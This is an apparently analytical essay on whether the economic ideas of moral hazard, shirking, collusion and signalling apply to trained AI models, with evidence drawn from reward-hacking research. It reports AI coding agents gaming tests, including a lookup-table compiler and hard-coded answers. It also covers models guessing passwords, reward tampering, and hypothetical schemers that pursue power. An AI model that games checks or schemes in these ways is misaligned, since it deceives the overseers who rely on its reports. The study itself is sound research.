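# Moral hazard, shirking, collusion and signalling applied to AI models that may have no intentions

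## What the four concepts assume, and what a trained model is

Moral hazard, shirking, collusion and signalling are concepts from microeconomics that explain people's conduct by what they stand to gain from it. Economists developed them for insurance customers, employees, rival sellers and job applicants, who know roughly what they want and can guess the consequences of their actions. Researchers now apply them to trained models, which are systems whose behaviour comes from adjusting a very large set of numbers, called parameters, using data or a score. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether such systems want or foresee anything. If they do not, an explanation based on what they stand to gain may still predict their behaviour, or it may lead people to look for the wrong remedy.

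A programming experiment, *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), shows how the disagreement arises. It set thirty tasks for AI coding agents, which are language models that write, run and revise programs on their own. The agents could see one set of tests for each task but not a second set, which only combined features that the written specification already required. One task was to write a C compiler, a program that translates source code in the language C into instructions a machine can run. In one run, OpenAI's agent Codex put the visible test programs through a compiler already installed on the machine and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its own compiler looked up each incoming program in the table and returned the stored answer. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Computer scientists call this specification gaming or reward hacking, which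 means scoring well on the stated measure of a task in a way its designers did not want.

An economist might describe Codex as a dishonest contractor. The client can check only the tests, and a lookup table looks just as good in the results as a real compiler but is much quicker and easier to write, so the contractor cheats. The same events can be described without a contractor. Codex was working inside a search program that compared candidate versions by their visible test scores. Earlier in the same run, it had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program selected the table instead because it passed 97% of the visible tests. This explains why the table survived but not how the model came to write it, and the contractor description is still tempting for that part. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained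 Composer on Fireworks*, the engineer Dmytro Dzhulgakov combined the two descriptions, first attributing a taste to models and then an effect to their training: "Models love to cheat. RL is really good at encouraging cheating." (RL is reinforcement learning, or training by score.)

### Moral hazard and the hidden-action model

A principal delegates a task, and an agent carries it out. Moral hazard arises when the principal cannot observe the agent's action and the two have different payoffs. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) traces the standard treatment, the hidden-action model, to work by Bengt Holmström in 1979 and by Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart in 1983. In this model, the principal sees the task's outcome, which depends partly on luck, and can tie payment only to that outcome.

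In the smallest version the agent either makes an effort or does not. Effort costs the agent c and raises the chance of success from pL to pH. The principal pays a bonus b for success and nothing for failure. An agent who makes the effort expects pH × b − c, and one who does not expects pL × b, so the bonus induces effort only if

b(pH − pL) ≥ c.

Suppose the task succeeds with probability pL = 0.5 without effort and pH = 0.8 with it, and effort costs the agent c = 3. The bonus must then be at least 3 / 0.3 = 10. At exactly 10, the agent's expected payoff is 5 with effort (0.8 × 10 − 3) and 5 without it (0.5 × 10). Theorists usually assume that the agent chooses effort when the payoffs are equal, since a slightly larger bonus would make effort the better choice anyway.

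The principal pays an average of 8 for effort that costs the agent 3, and cannot recover the difference if, as Dütting and colleagues assume, payments never run from agent to principal. If success is worth V to the principal, effort adds 0.3V to the expected result. If the principal could watch the agent work, effort would be worth buying whenever V is above 10. When effort is hidden, 0.3V must exceed 8, so V must be above about 26.7. When V is between 10 and 26.7, effort would produce more than it costs the agent, but the principal does better without it.

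The agent must also be willing to take the job, so the participation constraint requires the contract to give it at least as much as its best alternative. *Limited intelligence and performance-based compensation* (2021) states this as a minimum utility below which the agent declines. An agent who expects 5 from the contract will accept if the alternative is worth 4, but if the alternative is worth 6, the principal has to add 1, perhaps as a fixed wage. Dütting and colleagues let the agent opt out by including an action with zero cost. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) leaves this option out of its worked example, in which a worker in a gold mine has no alternative to the mine. A deployed language model is closer to the miner, because it may refuse a request but has no other employer to go to.

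The psychological assumptions come from the rule that the agent takes whichever action has the higher expected payoff, not from the inequality itself, which does not refer to a mind. For a human agent, that rule assumes foresight (the agent knows before acting that success brings a bonus and that effort makes success likelier), a preference for money over exertion, and a real choice between the two actions. *Multi-Agent Contracts* (2022) states outright that agents have no interest of their own in effort, because they bear the cost and the principal gets the benefit. *Contract Design Beyond Hidden-Actions* (2024) gives the field's founding question as "How do we incentivize people to work?"

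### Shirking, collusion and signalling

Shirking is supplying less effort than agreed because effort is a burden to the agent and hard to observe. Moral hazard is a situation, and shirking is one thing people do in it. Rauba and colleagues give the example of an employee who takes it easy when nobody monitors the work, and add that monitoring does not solve the problem because employees find ways around it. Poor work alone is not shirking, which also requires that the worker could have done more, disliked doing more, and expected to get away with doing less. A worker who lacks the skill could not have done more, and one who misunderstood the job was not holding back effort.

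Collusion is joint conduct that keeps prices above the competitive level, meaning the level that would result if each seller made its best reply to the others in a single round. In the textbook explanation, sellers keep prices high because they fear retaliation. Suppose two petrol stations each earn 5 a week at a high price. If one undercuts the other, it earns 8 for a week, until the other follows, and from then on each earns 2. The cut brings in 3 extra once and loses 3 every week afterwards, so an owner who looks a few weeks ahead leaves the price alone. This explanation assumes that the owner foresees the rival's response, prefers profit over time to profit now, and is free to change the price. Lawyers and economists dispute whether collusion requires an agreement, a threat of this kind, or only the high price, and the looser definitions assume less about what the sellers are thinking.

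Signalling is conveying hidden information through an observable act, often one that costs some types of sender more than others. Rauba and colleagues give the example of a used-car owner who offers a warranty because the car is sound. The owner of a bad car would have to pay for the repairs, so buyers learn something from the offer that they would not learn from an assurance that costs the seller little. (In Michael Spence's well-known model, the signal is education.) In the usual account, the seller knows the car's condition, anticipates how buyers will read the offer, and makes it for that reason. Signalling also needs an audience that can draw the inference, and it is the only one of the four concepts that depends on how somebody else interprets the act.

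### How a language model is made

A language model is first trained to predict text. In this stage, called pretraining, a program goes through a very large body of text and adjusts the model's parameters so that the model gives a higher probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next. The resulting model is not yet an assistant. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on the later stages of training, describes a model at this point that continues a quiz question with more questions, such as one about the capital of Italy, instead of answering it, because more questions usually follow the first in its data. Developers then train the model to imitate examples of good answers.

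Reinforcement learning usually comes last. The model produces attempts, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the reward, and the training program shifts the parameters so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more probable. The reward may reflect human preferences or come from a program that checks whether a proof holds or a test passes. *Controllable AI* (2026) writes the objective as maximising the expected value of R(x), where x is an output drawn from the model and R(x) is its reward. It describes the model at this stage as a policy, which is a rule, stored in the parameters, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The training program needs the reward to compute the change in the parameters, but the model need not receive the reward or represent it.

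A model's parameters normally stay fixed after training. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) summarises the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. A chatbot that recalls a user's name is reading it from text in its input, and its parameters haven't changed. Telling a model that it did a good job doesn't change its parameters either, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out. There are exceptions, such as the coding model from Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. Cursor collects users' interactions with the model, turns them into reward, and can produce an updated version every five hours.

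So a model in use can't respond to rewards in the way people ordinarily respond to pay. An employee who loses a bonus in March may work differently in April, but failing a task won't change how a model with fixed parameters behaves later unless somebody includes the failure in its input.

### Three things called incentives

Strictly, an incentive is a consequence that an agent foresees and that gives it a reason to act. Writers on AI use the word for at least three arrangements, only one of which clearly fits this definition.

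A user may promise a payoff in the prompt (the text given to the model), such as a $200 tip if the code passes its tests. No money changes hands, but the promise can still alter the output because the model's policy responds to text. Whether that counts as foreseeing a consequence and having a reason depends on what one thinks a language model is.

Reward in training changes a model's parameters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes training tasks that opened on a login screen with no password supplied. The tasks rewarded attempts that got past the screen by guessing common credentials, which in Anthropic's words "incentivized" the models to guess. In a separate evaluation, every Claude model the company tested tried to guess a login every time. The training tasks are an example of selection, though "incentivized" is a natural enough word for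 it. Selection makes behaviours more or less common according to their past results, whether or not anyone foresees those results.

The same document also shows why the distinction is hard to maintain. Anthropic found that in most long coding episodes at the start of reinforcement learning, the model wrote about a grader or a reward although the prompt had mentioned neither. The company thinks most of these episodes did not lead to gaming. Still, writing about how its work will be graded resembles foresight, and the model does this while the reward is changing its parameters.

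Payment to a firm is the easy case. Dütting and colleagues imagine a brand that hires an AI agent to write marketing material and pays by results, whereas companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic now charge mostly by the token or by subscription. The money would go to the company selling the service, whose managers can foresee the revenue, want it, and retrain or replace the AI model to get more of it. The hidden-action model applies to these managers with no philosophical difficulty, and the AI agent is part of their equipment.

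In the compiler case, the tests were a target the agent could read, and the search program used them to choose among candidates. The visible test score was not a training reward, because Zhao and colleagues did no training, and nobody paid Codex or offered to. Any effect of earlier training was already in the model's parameters.

### Structure, response and motive

Each of the four concepts combines claims about structure, response and motive, which need separate evidence. The structure is who gains from what and who knows what. The response is whether behaviour changes when payoffs change, by whatever route. The motive is whether the agent acts in order to gain. A conscientious nurse on a fixed salary, alone on a night shift, is in a situation with the structure of moral hazard but does not show the response. The search program in the compiler experiment did show the response, since it would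 have kept a different candidate under different tests, but nobody supposes that it had a motive.

| Concept | Structure | Response | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral hazard | The principal sees results but not actions, and payoffs differ | Effort appears once the bonus reaches c / (pH − pL) | The agent withholds effort because it costs more than it brings in |
| Shirking | Effort is costly to the worker and hard to check | Effort falls when checks become rarer | The worker prefers ease and expects to escape notice |
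| Collusion | All sellers gain from high prices, and each could gain briefly by undercutting | Prices fall when rivals can no longer detect or answer a cut | Sellers hold prices up for the sake of shared profit |
| Signalling | The sender has private information, and the act costs some types more | The act becomes rarer when observers stop reacting to it | The sender acts in order to influence what observers believe |

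For language models, information asymmetry is the best-supported part of the principal-agent structure. Rauba and colleagues point out that a supervising model does not see everything a subordinate model has read, cannot interpret its parameters, and may never see its reasoning. Their case for treating such systems as principal-agent problems also requires conflicting goals, for which they rely on experiments where models deceived people or covertly underperformed. It is harder to say whether this second condition describes structure or motive, because two parties can have different payoffs on paper without either of them pursuing anything, and the word "goals" tends to imply a motive.

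Experiments can test whether a model's behaviour responds to payoffs, but it is easy to confuse a change in payoffs with a change in the model's ability to pass the tests. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave three coding agents 145 problems with sound tests, and none of the agents hard-coded answers, by writing them in or reading them from the test file, on more than 2.1% of them. On nine further problems, the tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the problem statement, so honest work often could not pass. The agents hard-coded answers on two, three and four of these nine. This is what one would expect if behaviour follows payoffs, but the sample is small, and the problems themselves differed as well as the scoring. Zhao and colleagues came closer to varying the payoff alone by adding harder tests to the visible set. On a database task, the gap between visible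 and hidden pass rates fell from 35 percentage points to 9. On the C compiler task, it grew by 25 points, apparently because the agents could not satisfy all the tests at once.

Motive is even harder to establish. *Countdown-Code* (2026), another study of reward hacking, warns that passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones is not by itself evidence of hacking, since a program may simply be wrong. Zhao and colleagues therefore read the code. They class the lookup table as a deliberate exploit, but decline to say the same of a database program that passed every visible test and 35% of the hidden ones, because its parts were reasonable but failed to work together. Their distinction seems sound, since nobody would write 2,900 lines of stored answers while trying to build a real compiler. But ruling out incompetence does not establish whether the model produced the table for the sake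 of the score or because training had made that kind of output likely when tests are visible.

There are four competing views on how much it matters that a model's motives are missing or doubtful. One is that selection can stand in for intention, so if a process keeps only what succeeds, the economist's predictions hold whatever the agent has in mind. Critics of this view reply that training reward is not an incentive, because it changes the model without the model having to anticipate or want it. Others hold that language models do have intentions in the sense that matters, often on the basis of the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Finally, some writers attribute the relevant intentions to the developers, managers and users who choose what to train, deploy and pay for.

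## The view that selection can stand in for intention

Long before anyone applied economic theory to language models, economists had to defend it against the objection that it assumed motives people may not have. The textbook firm maximises profit, but real managers rarely know their cost and demand curves, and critics doubted a theory that relied on them. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, the economist Armen Alchian (1950) conceded that under uncertainty, "maximise profit" doesn't even tell a manager what to do. Each plan has a range of possible results, and if one plan has a higher average profit than another but a greater risk of a large loss, neither is the maximum.

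Alchian instead looked at which firms survive. Profitable firms stay in business and loss-making ones disappear, whatever their owners intended. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where the traffic will soon be, although no traveller chose that road for its petrol. If the petrol supplies move to another road, the traffic will appear there instead, even though no traveller has changed route.

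Alchian's business example concerns wages. Suppose wages rise and every employer says, truthfully, that he has not adjusted his workforce. In an invented illustration, fifty firms use ten workers per machine and fifty use six, so the average is eight. The higher wage hurts the first group more, and thirty of its firms close, compared with ten in the second group. The average among the survivors is then about 7.3. Employment per machine has fallen, as the theory of the profit-maximising firm predicts, even though no firm has changed the number of workers it uses per machine. "Individual motivation and foresight, while sufficient, are not necessary," Alchian wrote. He accepted that businesspeople have purposes, and later in the paper he added firms that imitate successful rivals or proceed by trial and error.

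### Buyers and traders who choose at random

Gary Becker's "Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory" (1962) reached a similar conclusion about consumers without eliminating anybody. Peck (2004), in *Teaching the Law of Downward Sloping Demand and Irrational Behavior*, works through the argument with numbers. Each buyer has an income of 100 and spends all of it on two goods. When the first good costs 1, a buyer can take any amount of it from 0 to 100 and spend the rest on the other good. If every point in that range is equally likely, the average purchase is 50. When the price rises to 2, the most anyone can buy is 50, and the average falls to 25. In general the average is

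income / (2 × price),

so the demand curve slopes down although no buyer has paid any attention to the price.

The choice need not be uniform either. If buyers spend an average share s of their income on the good, and s does not change with the price, the average purchase is s × income / price, which falls as the price rises. But an individual buyer may buy less when the price falls. When Peck simulated a price cut from 2 to 1, four of the fourteen buyers he listed did so.

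Becker's buyers respond to a higher price because it constrains them, putting some purchases out of reach at once. Alchian's mechanism takes time and works by driving firms out of the market. Becker used something like it for producers, as the statistician Cosma Shalizi explains in *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018). Firms cannot run losses forever, so a lower price drives some of them out and reduces supply.

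Becker tried to defend the usual assumption of rational choice by showing that the market results would hold even if it were false. Shalizi thinks this is backwards, because there is little reason to keep an assumption that makes no difference to the result. Moscati and Tubaro (2011), in *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory*, also judge the defence weak. If random buyers produce a downward-sloping demand curve, the curve is no evidence that real buyers reason about prices. Similarly, a change in a trained model's behaviour when payoffs change is not by itself evidence that the model reasons about payoffs.

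Another, older objection to Becker came from the economist Israel Kirzner, who replied that Becker had not eliminated rationality, because his buyers simply accept existing prices (Langlois, 2009, *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*). *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (Gode and Sunder, 1993) partly answered this with an experiment in which random traders produced the prices themselves.

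Their market was a double auction, in which buyers post bids and sellers post asking prices at any time, and a trade happens when a bid meets an ask. Each buyer had a private value for each unit, and each seller had a private cost. Business students traded in one version. In the others, twelve computer programs, six buying and six selling, posted random prices up to 200. Some of the programs could trade at a loss. The rest had an additional rule that stopped buyers from bidding above their value and sellers from asking below their cost. Sunder later described this strategy, in *The importance of structural rationality* (2023), as a single line of code with "no memory, no learning, no natural selection".

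Gode and Sunder measured efficiency as the total profit traders earned, divided by the most they could have earned between them. Duffy (2004), in *Agent-Based Models and Human Subject Experiments*, reports averages of 97.6% for the students, 98.7% for the programs with the no-loss rule and 78.3% for the programs without it. Sunder recalls that he and Gode spent months looking for a bug that would explain the result.

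This is partly because a buyer who values the good highly can draw higher bids than one who values it little, and the auction gives priority to the higher bid. So the most profitable units tend to trade first, without anyone arranging it. Sunder reports that in a simplified version of the market, binding bids and priority for the higher bid guarantee an expected efficiency of at least 75%, and letting sellers name prices as well raises the minimum to 81%.

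The claim about prices has held up less well than the claim about efficiency. *Zero is Not Enough* (Cliff and Bruten, 1997) showed that when supply and demand are not symmetrical, the average price among random traders can differ considerably from the competitive price, and that the difference can be calculated in advance. According to Duffy, Cliff and Bruten tried four shapes of supply and demand, and prices converged only in the one that Gode and Sunder had used. In the other three, the competitive price lay at the edge of the range in which random trades could occur, so the average price could not settle there. Programs with a simple learning rule came much closer to the human results.

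Gjerstad and Shachat argue in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency* that the no-loss rule is a minimal form of individual rationality, rather than a budget constraint that the market imposes, as Gode and Sunder call it. A buyer who has 100 and values the good at 60 can bid 80, and no market organiser knows her value or would have a reason to stop her. She refrains because she would lose by it. This seems right, and it changes what the experiment supports. The traders did not need to pursue profit, but the gain of about 20 percentage points came from a rule that depended on each trader's own payoff, and the programmers had to put that rule there.

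### Hawks and doves

In evolutionary game theory, players inherit their strategies instead of choosing them, and nobody has to write the rules they follow. A payoff is a change in the number of offspring. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the approach to biology in 1973 to explain why animals of the same species often settle disputes without serious fighting.

Suppose two animals want the same piece of food, worth 4. A "hawk" fights until it wins or suffers an injury that costs 10. A "dove" makes a display and retreats if the other attacks. Two hawks each have an even chance of winning or being hurt, so each expects (4 − 10) / 2 = −3. A hawk that meets a dove gets 4 and the dove gets 0. Two doves get 2 each on average. If a share p of the population are hawks, the expected payoffs are:

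hawk: −3p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 7p

dove: 0p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − 2p

These are equal when p = 0.4. Hawks leave more offspring than doves when they are rarer than that and fewer when they are more common, so the population settles at 40% hawks. If the food is worth 6 instead of 4, the same calculation gives 60%.

Two calculating players with these payoffs would fight at the same rates. In the symmetric equilibrium of the ordinary game, each fights with probability 0.4 when the prize is 4 and 0.6 when it is 6. Selection also produces the same waste as self-interest. At 40% hawks the average payoff is 1.2. A population of only doves would average 2, but hawks would spread through it because a single hawk among doves does better than they do.

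Selection responds to a change more slowly than calculation does, though. Calculating players who learn that the prize has risen to 6 can fight more often in the next contest. The animal population is still 40% hawks at that point, and the proportion changes only as the animals reproduce.

### What selection requires

Selection can produce the same behaviour as incentives only under certain conditions. There must be variation, since a behaviour that never occurs cannot spread, and retention, meaning that successful behaviour persists or is copied. There must also be enough rounds for differences in payoff to outweigh luck, and the environment must stay roughly the same throughout. Finally, the payoff the economist has in mind must be the one that affects survival. If profits did not affect whether a firm stayed open, competition would not favour profitable conduct.

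Alchian wrote that how common a behaviour becomes depends on both the chance that somebody tries it and the chance that it survives once tried. The lookup table in the compiler experiment needed both to happen. Success is also relative to the available alternatives, so selection may settle on something well short of the best. Alchian compared trial and error to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of one rock without reaching the top of the mound. If conditions change between attempts, even comparing one attempt with the next becomes unreliable.

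A firm's long life is weak evidence of good management unless one knows how many firms started out, because in a large enough group some will last by luck. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off to toss coins and each pair plays until the two players are level again. At one toss a second, eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years.

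Under these conditions, selection supports predictions about averages and long-run tendencies. Alchian predicted that the characteristics of the set of firms will change, though those of any particular firm need not. Selection normally can't be used to predict what a single firm will do on the day a new tax begins.

Selection can equip organisms to adjust to conditions that have varied in the past. Some species of water flea, for example, grow protective spines or helmets when they detect chemicals from a predator. Their ancestors lived both with and without predators, and selection favoured those that could adjust. A single water flea can therefore respond within its own lifetime without foresight, but the response is reliable only for changes like those its ancestors met.

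### When evolved things count as agents

Biologists often describe organisms as though they had goals. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha asks when this is legitimate. He distinguishes treating an organism as an agent from treating natural selection as an agent that picks the best design, and he is more sympathetic to the first. His main condition is "unity of purpose", meaning that the organism's evolved traits must work together towards a single overall goal, such as survival and reproduction.

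Not everything that evolves meets this condition. Some mice carry a stretch of DNA, the t-haplotype, that a male can pass to about 90% of his offspring instead of the usual half, even though males with two copies are generally sterile. This DNA spreads despite harming the animals that carry it, so treating all of a mouse's genes as serving one goal is misleading. Even where the condition holds, it justifies a way of describing and predicting behaviour, and does not require us to conclude that a plant growing towards the light has thoughts.

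A pricing program whose training used one profit figure might meet Okasha's condition fairly easily. A language model is a harder case because each stage of its training uses a different criterion. The resulting tendencies may fit together, but training does not guarantee it, and a model that is honest in conversation may still cheat on a coding test. Describing what training favoured in a particular kind of task is therefore safer than attributing an overall goal to the model.

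### Training a model and choosing between models

Reinforcement learning meets several of the requirements for selection fairly well. The model produces many varied attempts, its parameters retain the effect of the scores, and the training program can repeat the process many times under the same scoring rule. When developers change the rule and train again, economists can reasonably expect average behaviour to move towards whatever now scores well.

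This view is weakest at explaining how a cheat first arises, because reward can only reinforce what the model has already done. Suppose a cheat would earn full marks but the model produces it only once in a million attempts. The chance that it occurs at all in 100,000 attempts is roughly 10%. A person who understood the scoring might think of it on the first day. A model that writes out its reasoning about the grader may also find such a cheat much sooner than blind variation would suggest, and selection is then only part of the explanation.

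Retention works differently in a language model than among firms. When a bakery closes, its competitors' recipes stay the same, but a language model uses the same parameters for many tasks, so rewarding one behaviour can alter others. Selection explains why the Claude models learned to guess passwords in the training tasks that rewarded it, but it does not explain how far such a habit spreads, which depends on how the model generalises.

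The largest difference comes after training, when the parameters are normally fixed. If an operator then announces a new penalty, selection has not yet acted on it. The model may still respond, because training with many stated rewards and penalties could have produced a general tendency to follow them, much as the water flea's ancestry produced its helmet. It would then be reasonable to predict how the model will respond to familiar kinds of penalty, but someone would have to test it on unfamiliar ones. Frequent retraining, such as Cursor's five-hour cycle, shortens the delay before selection can act on a new penalty but doesn't remove it.

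Developers also select when they choose which version of a model to release. Retention is nearly perfect, because a company can copy the parameters exactly. But the candidates are few, the criteria change from one release to the next, and a version may win a close comparison by luck. The process is more like breeding dogs than natural selection, because the people choosing can say what they want and anticipate some of the results. Competition between companies is closer to Alchian's case. If customers prefer assistants that flatter them, the companies that happen to sell flattering assistants will grow, even if none of them set out to produce flattery.

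## The view that training reward is not an incentive

Selection can explain why rewarded behaviour becomes common in a model without assuming that the model foresaw anything. Some AI researchers conclude that nobody should call training reward an incentive. In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that reward changes a policy and that a trained model will not usually come to pursue reward. Sam Ringer restated part of the argument in *Models Don’t “Get Reward”* (2022) for readers who, like him, had pictured training as a kind of payment.

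Ringer argues that a model in training does not receive reward the way a dog receives a biscuit for sitting on command. The dog gets the biscuit and learns that sitting brings biscuits, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning only the training program uses the score. To illustrate, Ringer imagines that the model is conscious. It would wake with no memories, act, lose consciousness and wake again slightly altered, without ever having seen a score. He compares this to asking a hundred dogs to sit, breeding from those that do and killing the others. "No dog ever gets given a biscuit," but eventually the dogs sit on command.

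The comparison is imperfect. A breeder needs no idea why a dog sits, whereas a training program calculates how each parameter affected the probability of the scored attempts, and it alters one model instead of replacing a population. A biscuit also works partly without the dog's expecting anything, because the taste sets off changes in its brain that make sitting likelier. But the dog remembers earlier biscuits too, and can sit now in order to get another. That expectation makes the biscuit an incentive in the strict sense, and the ordinary training process does not supply it. (Developers can build systems that take reward as an input, but Ringer is writing about the common kind, which do not.)

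Turner's argument also covers what a model ends up pursuing. He imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to this, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. Turner sees no reason why the robot would seize the button if it later learned that the button alters its parameters. Its training strengthened decisions about rubbish, and pressing the button would train it to press buttons instead of putting rubbish in the bin.

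One reply is that training selects for high reward and so must produce models that want high reward. Turner answers that natural selection favoured genes that spread, yet few animals want to spread their genes. Selecting for reward also selects for whatever accompanied it during training. Ringer gives the example of CoinRun, a video game in which researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin to the left, the agent still ran to the right. This shows that reward does not always determine what a learner picks up, but it does not show whether reward acts as selection or as an incentive, because a dog given biscuits for fetching a ball, always from the same corner of the garden, might also keep running to that corner.

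### A better action that the policy almost never takes

Suppose a policy chooses between two actions in each episode (a scored attempt at a task). Action A gives a reward of 1 and action B gives 100, but the policy picks B only once in a million episodes. A person who knew these rewards would switch to B at once. Training can't reinforce B until the policy happens to choose it, which takes a million episodes on average, and there is a 37% chance that a million episodes will pass without it. After those million episodes, the person would have a total reward of 100 million and the policy about 1 million.

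Once B has occurred, the change can be abrupt. In the simplest form of the method, the training program adjusts a single number, the log-odds of B, which is ln(p / (1 − p)) when p is the probability of B. After each episode it changes this number by:

step size × reward × (1 − p), if the policy chose B

−step size × reward × p, if the policy chose A

With a step size of 0.1, each episode of A lowers the log-odds by about one ten-millionth, so rewarding A, the worse action, makes B very slightly rarer. The first B raises the log-odds by 10, which takes p from one in a million to about 2%. The next B comes about fifty episodes later and takes p above 99%. Real training programs usually limit the size of each change, so the rise would be more gradual, but no step size shortens the initial wait. Raising B's reward from 100 to 100,000 wouldn't shorten it either, because the reward has no effect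 until the policy produces B.

Some theorems guarantee that reinforcement learning will find the best policy, but they assume that the learner keeps trying every action. Turner points out that a system acting in the real world cannot do this, because some actions would destroy it.

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested how much the starting probability matters. They rewarded small language models for producing one particular film quotation and gave no credit for near misses. One of the models, Qwen3-1.7B, produced the quotation in 0.48% of attempts before this training and 10% afterwards. When the researchers first taught the same model the quotation, it started at 14% and the same reward raised it to 98.7%. When they first trained the quotation out of it, it started at 0% and stayed there.

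Another model initially solved a competition mathematics problem in 3.9% of attempts. Training that rewarded only the right answer raised its success rate to 10%, while training that also rewarded intermediate steps raised it to 92%. Developers can therefore use partial credit to train a model to do something it rarely does, if they know the steps well enough to score them.

The same researchers also replaced the reward with random numbers. An employee whose pay had nothing to do with her work would have no reason to work differently, but the models changed considerably. After training on 100 mathematics prompts, a version of OLMo 3 fell from 86% to about 32% on a test of school mathematics, while a Qwen model specialised in mathematics improved. Clay and colleagues explain that a model's most probable answers come up most often, so they receive most of the random reward and become even more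 probable. This raises a model's score if its usual answers are right and lowers it if they are wrong. Whatever the exact mechanism, an incentive could not have produced this result, because every answer received the same reward on average.

Treating reward as pay and treating it as a change to the policy lead to different predictions in several other situations.

| Situation | If reward is an incentive | If reward only changes the policy |
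|---|---|---|
| A better action exists but is untried | The agent switches on learning what it pays | Nothing changes until the action occurs in training |
| Developers announce a new scoring rule | The agent adjusts by the time the rule takes effect | Behaviour shifts only after training under the new rule |
| Somebody promises a single large payment | The agent works harder, if it trusts the promise | The payment comes after the act, and affects later acts only through further training |
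| Training ends | The agent has no further reason to earn reward | The trained behaviour continues |

The right-hand column describes a policy like the CoinRun agent's, which can learn about the scoring only through training. The rows on announcements and promises are harder to interpret for a language model, because it may respond to either out of a trained habit of following stated rules, without wanting the reward.

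The last row is also less decisive than it looks. *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, accepts that the behaviour of reward-seeking models after training is hard to predict. Such a model might act as though it were still in training, since it could be. It would then look just like a model that had only acquired habits.

### Gaming a test and pursuing the score

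By 2025, reward hacking was common enough that people asked Turner whether it had proved him wrong. He replied that the term covers both specification gaming, such as Codex's lookup table, and pursuing the reward signal for its own sake, for example by rewriting the scoring program so that it always returns the highest number. A model that pursued the signal would reliably choose reward over a finished task if it could have only one. Turner's 2022 argument was about such models, and he thinks almost all the cheating observed so far is specification gaming.

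His main evidence is a 2024 study, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude by degrees to alter its own reward function. According to Turner, Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. This is good evidence against a strong drive to tamper, but weaker evidence against the pursuit of reward in general, because doing the task might be the easiest way for a model that cared only about reward to get it. Turner accepts that researchers have no reliable way to tell why a model took an action. Even a model that writes about getting a higher reward may be using the word loosely to mean doing well, or repeating phrasing learned from text about AI.

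Turner has also withdrawn one of his arguments. In 2022 he thought the pursuit of reward would have trouble getting started, because an untrained robot would have no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. But a language model's pretraining text includes material about reinforcement learning and about clever machines that always seek more reward. If a model reasons this way before getting a high score, training can strengthen that reasoning. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did, though he still predicts that it will not arise spontaneously.

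Turner has specified what would refute that prediction. A published study would have to show a system choosing reward without task completion over task completion without reward more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks. The system would have to try to influence the reward signal itself, and the tendency would have to come from ordinary reinforcement learning, not from instructions or demonstrations. In a stricter version of the test, the researchers would also have to rule out imitation, for instance by finding the same tendency in a model whose pretraining text contained nothing about AI. He adds that even a positive result would not mean that reward is by definition what a model pursues.

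### Different motives behind the same behaviour

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, ask which motives training is likely to favour. They treat a model's decisions as the product of "cognitive patterns", which are computations inside the model that influence its behaviour. A pattern gains influence if it leads to behaviour that causes training to strengthen it. They define a motive as a pattern that favours actions it represents as leading to some result. Mallen and Shlegeris use this scheme to predict behaviour, and do not claim that each motive corresponds to a separate part of the model.

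They set out the argument as a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. In their example, a coding agent's reward is the number of tests it passes plus a grade from another model. Arrows run from the agent's actions to the tests and the grade, from these to reward, and from reward to how much influence the pattern behind those actions has once the model is in use. Further arrows lead to later consequences, such as long-term power. To judge how well a motive would do in training, one finds what it aims at on the graph and asks whether pursuing that would also increase the pattern's later influence.

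Motives aimed at different points on the graph can earn equally high reward. A reward-seeker pursues reward itself. It belongs to a wider class that Mallen and Shlegeris call fitness-seekers, some of which might pursue deployment instead. A schemer pursues an outcome further along the graph, such as long-term power, and earns reward because it cannot reach that outcome if developers discard it. A "kludge" is a collection of narrower aims, such as passing tests in coding tasks and pleasing the grader in conversation, that together earn as much reward as a single aim would. The motive that developers intend may earn less than any of these. For example, a model that aims only to write correct code will lose reward whenever a faulty test requires a wrong answer.

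If all three motives produce the same behaviour in training, reward cannot favour one over another. Mallen and Shlegeris compare the problem to Bayesian inference, in which evidence changes the odds between hypotheses only if it is more likely under one than under another. Suppose, for illustration, that the initial probabilities are 70% for a kludge, 20% for reward-seeking and 10% for scheming. If all three would act alike in every episode, these probabilities would be the same after a billion episodes.

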